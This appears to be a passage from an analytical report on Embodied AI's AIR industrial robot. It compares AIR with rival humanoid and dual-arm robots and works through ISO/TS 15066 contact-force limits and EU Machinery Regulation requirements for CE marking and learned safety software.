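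Some of the percentages are comparisons rather than success rates. The G2's 80 to 90 percent compares it with a person, so it could work at 85 percent of a worker's pace and almost never drop a tablet. Google also advertises success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than those of an earlier model. If these are relative gains, a robot that went from 40 to 80 percent would count as a 100 percent improvement and still fail one time in five. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that these gains come from laboratory tests, so they are separate from the Mercedes-Benz result.

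Ranking these robots would require testing them all on the same bin of parts and measuring successes, time and human help in the same way. No such test seems to exist. Until one does, a factory would learn more from a week's trial with its own parts than from any of the published rates.

### Whether a factory robot needs a human-like body

Mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert argues that "there aren’t many industrial scenarios where the full-body form factor truly adds value". A robot at a bench works with its hands, and factories have used standard arms for decades. A new torso, base and perhaps legs add cost and parts that can fail. Gravert therefore considers hands on ordinary arms simpler, more reliable and quicker to install than a full humanoid.

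Google DeepMind (2026) argues the opposite, that a roughly human shape suits workplaces because people built them for human movements. A robot there has to reach, bend and balance in tight spaces. A robot with this shape can take a person's place at a bench without the workplace being rebuilt, and if it can move around, it can work at several benches. Each side favours the form it is working on, so their arguments are best tested on a particular job.

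A factory might have four benches, each building a different product and each needing the cable-and-socket job done for two hours a day. With fixed arms, the factory would have to buy four pairs, and each pair would stand idle for most of the shift. One mobile robot could do two hours at each bench. Even if it cost twice as much as a fixed pair, the factory would pay half as much in total. Three moves a day, at ten minutes each for driving and checking the cameras, would add half an hour.

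If the same four benches stand on one assembly line and a board arrives at every bench each minute, all four need a robot at the same time, so the factory has to buy four machines either way. At the same prices, four mobile robots cost twice as much as four fixed pairs and hardly use their wheels, so mimic is right in this case. Whether the wheels are worth the extra money therefore depends on whether the factory makes many products in small batches or one product in large numbers.

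The mobile body has one advantage even on the line, which is that someone can roll the robot away if it breaks down and a worker can take over at the bench. Arms bolted to the bench may be in the way. Mimic's supporters could reply that a worker can push a pair of standard arms around on a cart, giving the factory much of this flexibility without a humanoid. The cart works well if the robot moves once a week, but less well if it moves several times a day.

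The hardest step may be turning the connector the right way up, and neither wheels nor legs help with that. Mimic's hands could roll it between their fingers, whereas a two-finger gripper would have to put it down and pick it up again, or pass it to the other arm. Mimic focuses on this part of the problem. *A new generation of robots is taking shape in Switzerland* (Allen, 2026) includes a photograph of a mimic robot working on a wire harness, a bundle of cables much like those in the example.

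But hands with many joints are hard to control. In Google DeepMind's July tests, Apollo's five-fingered hands tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts and succeeded at a task with a ziplock bag in 40 percent. A pair of fixed arms with two-finger grippers reached 74.2 percent at general picking and placing. These results aren't conclusive, because the tasks differ and a newer model has since replaced the one tested, but they suggest that a factory should buy the simplest hand that can do its job.

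Legs would add little to this job. They could help on stairs or where there is no room for a wide base, but few assembly benches are in such places. AIR lies between mimic's arms and a full humanoid like Apollo 2, since it can drive between benches but does not have to balance. AgiBot's G2, Humanoid's wheeled robot and UMA's planned industrial robot are similar compromises.

Embodied AI's own record partly supports mimic's position, since the product that already works on a customer's line is its fixed two-arm cell. The company has to show that AIR's mobility is worth the extra cost. It can do so only if AIR learns several jobs, because a mobile robot that can do the job at only one of the four benches does the same work as a fixed robot at a higher price.

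Most robots are still far from learning new jobs on demand. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects a turning point when a robot can complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings from simple instructions. Chi reports that, on optimistic assumptions, Wang expects this in two to three years.

### AIR's position among these rivals

Embodied AI is far behind in scale. AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, while there could be anywhere from one to a few dozen AIRs. Buying parts in large numbers lowers their price, and Chinese makers also have nearby suppliers that can usually deliver a revised part within weeks. According to industry statistics cited by Chi, a robot motor that cost 50,000 to 60,000 yuan in 2018 now costs 500 to 600. Embodied AI, a small Swiss company, can buy cheap motors too, but it probably has to develop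 parts of AIR's unusual cable drive itself and make them in small numbers.

The gap in funding is also large. Humanoid's July round was roughly a hundred times the CHF 1 million in grants and prizes that Embodied AI has listed. Mimic had raised more than $20 million by November 2025, and UMA was reportedly seeking about $40 million before its launch but has not confirmed how much it received. Embodied AI has also taken money from investors, but the amount is not known, so it is unclear how far its funding trails mimic's. It almost certainly cannot afford to develop a general robot model on Google's scale, so its practice of training small models for specific tasks makes sense.

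AIR differs from these robots most clearly in its light arms. It can lift only up to 5 kg per arm, whereas the previous Apollo could lift 25 kg. This hardly matters for cables or tablets, but it could prevent AIR from handling heavier car parts. The lighter arms should make contact with people gentler. However, AgiBot's robots already work alongside staff at Longcheer, so working near people will not distinguish AIR. Embodied AI would have to show that the arms let AIR work closer to people, or faster beside them, than a heavier robot can.

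AIR's training time is less unusual than the launch coverage suggests. Cardenas also says training takes a few weeks for Apollo 2, and AgiBot needs one to two weeks to copy a workstation. According to Xu's article, David Kehr, who runs Schaeffler's humanoid business, named faster training and safety standards among the industry's main hurdles. AIR would have an advantage if it could reliably learn a new task in a few days, but taking a month only puts it level with its rivals.

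Training data is probably a more lasting problem. Text is plentiful on the internet, but someone has to pay to make most recordings of robots handling objects. AgiBot can collect them from a large fleet and wants to build the world's largest data platform for robots. Mimic records people at work, so it can gather data before it installs any robots. Embodied AI mostly has to rely on teleoperation and the robots it has already deployed.

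Still, the difference is smaller than the fleet sizes suggest. A policy would learn little about handling cables from another thousand recordings of a G2 placing the same tablet in the same fixture. For one narrow task, a few hundred good demonstrations at the customer's own bench may be more useful than all of those recordings. Embodied AI can also build on other people's work, such as π0.5 or the large dataset AgiBot open-sourced in 2024. Its disadvantage will be greatest when a customer wants one robot to do many different jobs, which is also when AIR's wheels would be most useful.

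Despite its size, AgiBot has not solved the problem of finding profitable work for its robots. Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, says the main limit on wider adoption is a shortage of commercially viable uses, not manufacturing capacity. This leaves room for a small company that knows a few factory jobs very well. Embodied AI's paid pilots suggest it has found some such jobs, but AIR still has to win customers of its own.

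## Safety beside workers and the CE marking planned for 2027

Embodied AI bases its case that AIR can work without a cage mainly on the robot's mechanics. According to ICTjournal, the company presents the light, yielding arms as a central part of AIR's safety. Netzwoche reports that the company also says the specification ISO/TS 15066:2016 guided the design, which is a weaker claim than compliance. Embodied AI has published no contact measurements.

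ISO/TS 15066 gives engineers limits to design for, but a robot that met all of them would not be certified as a result. Someone still has to check the finished robot. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, advises that in day-to-day practice people must measure a cobot's impact with suitable devices.

### How ISO/TS 15066 limits contact

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four ways of working near people that the specification allows. The robot can stop when someone comes near, let a person guide it by hand, adjust its speed to the distance between them, or limit its power and force. AIR's yielding arms suggest that it limits power and force, the only one of the four methods with limits for a collision. Embodied AI has not said which methods AIR uses, and a robot can combine several.

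The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something, such as a finger between the gripper and the bench. In transient contact, the body part can recoil. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots compares the first to clamping and the second to a bump. For a bump of less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force it allows for clamping.

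*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits largely to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts before injury, so a robot that stays within the limits should not injure anyone, at least with a blunt surface.

A force limit does not directly tell an engineer how fast the arm may move, so the specification converts it into a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the person's soft tissue. When they collide, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the spring holds the energy

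½μv² = F²/(2k)

where v is the speed at which the two approach each other, F is the force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with the effective mass of the robot, m_R, which is the mass the person feels in the collision:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Solving for the speed gives the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot bounces off afterwards, because the force has already peaked.

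### How much faster a light arm may move

For the chest, the specification allows 280 newtons in a brief impact and assumes a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. AIR's arm weighs about 2 kg, so its effective mass when empty is 1 kg and the reduced mass μ is about 0.98 kg. The speed limit is then 280/√(0.98 × 25,000), or about 1.8 m/s. With a 5 kg load, the effective mass rises to 6 kg and the speed limit falls to about 0.8 m/s.

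The table compares this with a 20 kg arm and adds two cases for the hand, the body part most likely to be near the robot's gripper at a bench. The specification assigns the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kg, and allows a force of 280 N in a brief impact and 140 N when the hand is trapped.

| Contact | 2 kg arm, empty | 2 kg arm with 5 kg | 20 kg arm, empty | 20 kg arm with 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
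| Chest, free to recoil | 1.79 m/s | 0.78 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 1.67 m/s | 1.38 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.51 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

Where an arm could hit a worker's chest, the light arm is allowed to move almost three times as fast as the heavy one when both are empty, but less than one and a half times as fast when both carry 5 kg. The advantage is therefore greatest for small parts such as cable connectors. If the arm hits a free hand, making it ten times heavier adds little to the force, because a hand is so light that even a 2 kg arm knocks it aside.

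A trapped hand can't move aside, so the arm's weight matters again. The last row follows Zanella and colleagues' suggestion to treat a trapped body part as immovable. The specification lowers the permitted force but keeps the person's mass in the formula, which would allow higher speeds. Their approach seems safer for AIR, which pushes plugs into sockets and could also trap a hand between its two arms.

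AIR's compliance should help if the motors keep pushing after the first impact. The hypothetical cable-driven arm described earlier had a stiffness of about 890 N/m at the hand, so its motors would have to drive it about 16 cm past the point of contact before the push reached 140 newtons. The rigid arm from the earlier comparison would reach that force in 7 mm. The cable-driven arm loses this advantage if its controller corrects for the stretch.

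The half-the-mass rule is approximate. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too strict but missed hazards in some postures, because the effective mass depends on how the arm is bent and which way it moves. If AIR swings an outstretched arm sideways into someone, the person mostly feels the mass of the arm, but if it pokes them with the same arm held straight, they also feel the mass of the torso because the elbow can't fold.

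The motors in AIR's torso probably add little to the effective mass, because the cables isolate them from the impact at first. In the example, the chest is 28 times as stiff as the arm's cable drive, and the force peaks after about 10 milliseconds, before the cable has stretched much.

### Hazards the formula leaves out

AIR's wheels are the most obvious omission, because ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, originally dealt with arms on fixed bases, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*. AIR's total weight is not public, but if it were 100 kg and all of that mass counted when the torso rolled into a worker's chest, the speed limit would be about 0.33 m/s, a quarter of walking speed. If the robot reaches forward while driving, the arm's speed adds to the base's.

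The worker's own speed also counts. Someone who walks at 1 m/s into a hand holding 5 kg exceeds the 0.78 m/s limit even if the robot is standing still. A robot can't completely prevent this, but it can keep its arms folded when idle.

An object the robot holds can be more dangerous than its arm. Nelson Shea asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable application, a question that cannot be answered with the formula. The specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. If a body part tolerates 200 newtons per square centimetre and the corner of a metal bracket touches it over 0.2 cm², the permitted force is only 40 newtons. The empty arm's speed limit against the chest would then fall from 1.8 to about 0.26 m/s. Pressure limits do not cover burns, so a soldering iron or a part fresh from an oven needs separate protection.

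The head needs different treatment from the chest or hands. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should prevent contact with the face and skull wherever reasonably practicable, and no extra force is allowed there for brief impacts. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, which covers contact between people and machines in general, gives limits only for the body up to the shoulders. A worker who bends down to pick up a screw can easily bring their head to the height of AIR's hands.

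A falling load can do more damage than a collision with the arm. A 5 kg part that falls one metre lands with about 49 joules of energy, roughly 31 times the formula's limit for the chest. A lighter arm does not reduce this risk, but a gripper that holds on when the power fails, a lower payload, or safety shoes can.

Cables bring hazards of their own. In the earlier example, a 5 kg part slipped from the hand and the stretched cable made the hand jump up by about 55 mm. Without damping, the hand would reach about 2 m/s, which is above the formula's limit for an empty arm, and it could be moving toward someone's face. If the shoulder cable snapped while the arm held 5 kg straight out, the hand would swing down at up to 3.5 m/s. A second cable or a brake at the joint could prevent the swing, but Embodied AI has not said whether AIR has either.

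### How AIR can get its CE marking

When ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, it copied the limits from the 2016 specification unchanged into an annex of the standard's second part, according to Zanella and colleagues. Embodied AI can therefore refer to either document for them.

Under the revision, only an application can also count as collaborative, not a robot in itself. The application is the robot together with its gripper, the parts it handles, the workbench and the task. AIR might pass with a plastic connector and fail at the same bench with a sheet-metal bracket. AIR's main attraction is that it learns new tasks, but each one needs at least a new review of the risks and perhaps new force measurements. It is unclear whether Embodied AI's one-month training period includes this work.

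The CE marking concerns the law, which is separate from the standard. From 20 January 2027, the legal requirements for machinery will come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Machines that reach the EU market before then must meet the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025), but AIR will almost certainly arrive later.

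Some sources give the starting date as 14 January, but a correction to the law moved that original date by six days, according to IBF Solutions. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) still used the original date in October 2026. Industry associations asked to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027 in CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but left the January date in place.

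The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules matter for AIR because people can control it remotely, and someone who hijacked the teleoperation link could move its arms while a worker was beside the robot. Under the rules, connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks.

Embodied AI can probably do the conformity assessment itself. The regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, only for certain categories of machines and safety components, and industrial robots as such are not among them. For other machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documents, signs the declaration and attaches the marking. A CE marking on AIR in 2027 would make Embodied AI legally responsible for its safety claim, but it might not mean that anyone else had tested the robot.

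Until AIR has the marking, a factory in the EU cannot lawfully use it in regular production. The rules for trials are less clear. The regulation exempts research machines used temporarily in laboratories, but that would not cover a production line. The trials reported in November may have taken place away from the line, behind a barrier or outside the EU. Neither Swiss article names the sites or says whether workers shared the space with the robot.

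### When learned software needs outside assessment

The rules are stricter if machine learning is responsible for safety. If a machine contains a machine-learning system that is at least partly "self-evolving" and has the job of "ensuring safety functions", the regulation requires a notified body to assess that system. The notified body would not have to examine the rest of the robot.

Whether AIR's trained systems need outside assessment probably depends on whether they are "ensuring safety functions". Embodied AI can argue that a policy that works out how to pick up a cable has no safety function if the arm's low weight and a conventional speed limiter protect people from the policy's mistakes. If AIR relied on a trained camera system to spot a worker's hand and slow down, that system would be ensuring safety and would probably need outside assessment.

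AIR might be exempt from the regulation's rules on "self-evolving" systems if the term covers only those that keep learning after delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, notes that the regulation does not define the term and that it could also cover models that finish learning before delivery, which are much more common. AIR may fall in between, because Embodied AI can collect new recordings at a factory, retrain the policy and install the new version. The company could avoid the question by keeping learned software out of the robot's safety functions.

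The robot cannot loosen its safety limits by learning. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard. Even if a learned policy could finish a task sooner by moving the robot at 2 m/s, the robot would still have to obey a 0.8 m/s limit.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Until July 2026, AI responsible for safety in a machine was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems have not applied directly to machinery since 27 July 2026. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

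Even then, the new rules may not affect AIR. The UK government explains them in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine is in a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment. Software that only automates a job has no safety function. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

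AI can also be a safety component if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A policy that swings a heavy part beside a worker might meet this definition. AIR's light arms make it easier to argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody, because a wrong movement can do less harm. If AIR falls outside the listed categories, it does not meet the second condition anyway.

If Embodied AI uses learned software for safety, the outside assessment will be compulsory from January 2027, but the detailed AI requirements may not exist until August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation so far. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

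Other laws will apply whatever AIR's software does. CMS's *Physical AI* lists new product liability rules, which EU countries must adopt by 9 December 2026, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027.

### Whether safe mechanics can make up for an unproven policy

Safe mechanics greatly reduce what Embodied AI has to prove about its policy. For a customer to be 95 percent sure that the policy caused a dangerous collision less than once in a million hours, the robots would have to work for about three million hours without one. That would take 750 robots a full year at 4,000 hours each, and the company would have to start again if a retrained policy behaved differently.

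If the arm can't hit anyone hard enough to hurt them, the policy's mistakes matter much less, and a laboratory can measure the force of a collision in days. This approach also comes first under the Machinery Regulation, which requires manufacturers to remove or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

Mechanical protection also works without a reaction time. In the chest example, the force peaks after about 10 milliseconds. A policy that acts 30 times a second takes a new camera image only every 33 milliseconds, so the force has often peaked before the next image.

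But a light arm is safe only below a certain speed. If AIR carried 5 kg at the 1.8 m/s permitted for an empty arm, it would hit a chest with about 650 newtons, more than twice the force limit. A system separate from the policy has to enforce the speed limit and adjust it for what the robot is holding. If that system treated a loaded hand as empty, it would allow this collision.

The simplest solution is to assume a full load at all times and never exceed 0.8 m/s. If a job involves six arm movements of 60 cm each, this adds only about two and a half seconds to the cycle, ignoring acceleration. For a robot that handles a part every 30 seconds, that delay seems worth accepting for a much simpler safety case. But the robot would lose most of the speed advantage of a light arm, and it would still have to slow to about 0.2 m/s wherever it could trap a hand.

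Other companies place more emphasis on detecting people. Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* describes an arm, the MR-1, with the same 5 kg payload as AIR and a top speed of 10 m/s. The arm senses nearby moving objects and adjusts its speed, and it already has a CE marking. Agility, a US company, is developing a system that lets its humanoid, Digit, detect people. Knutsson reports that the company plans to have outside organisations certify the system.

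Detection lets a robot work fast when nobody is near, but it must catch every person who approaches. A light arm still offers protection when a camera misses someone, but it has to move slowly even when nobody is near. AIR could combine the two approaches, using a conventional laser scanner to stop its base before it reaches a person and relying on its light arms to protect people from accidental contact at the bench.

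The robot's mechanical design helps least when the harm does not come from the arm's own movement. If the robot picks up a knife by the handle and turns the blade towards a worker, it can cause a serious injury at very low force. It might also drop a part on someone's foot or leave a hot part where a worker will reach for it. Embodied AI would have to prevent such mistakes through the choice of task, the gripper or a fixed barrier, or show that the policy avoids them.

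The cable-and-socket job is a good first task for safety because the parts are light and fairly blunt, and the worst likely mistake is a bent pin. A factory that later uses AIR to carry 5 kg metal parts would lose much of the benefit of the light arms and have to assess the risks again, even if the robot learned the new task within a month.
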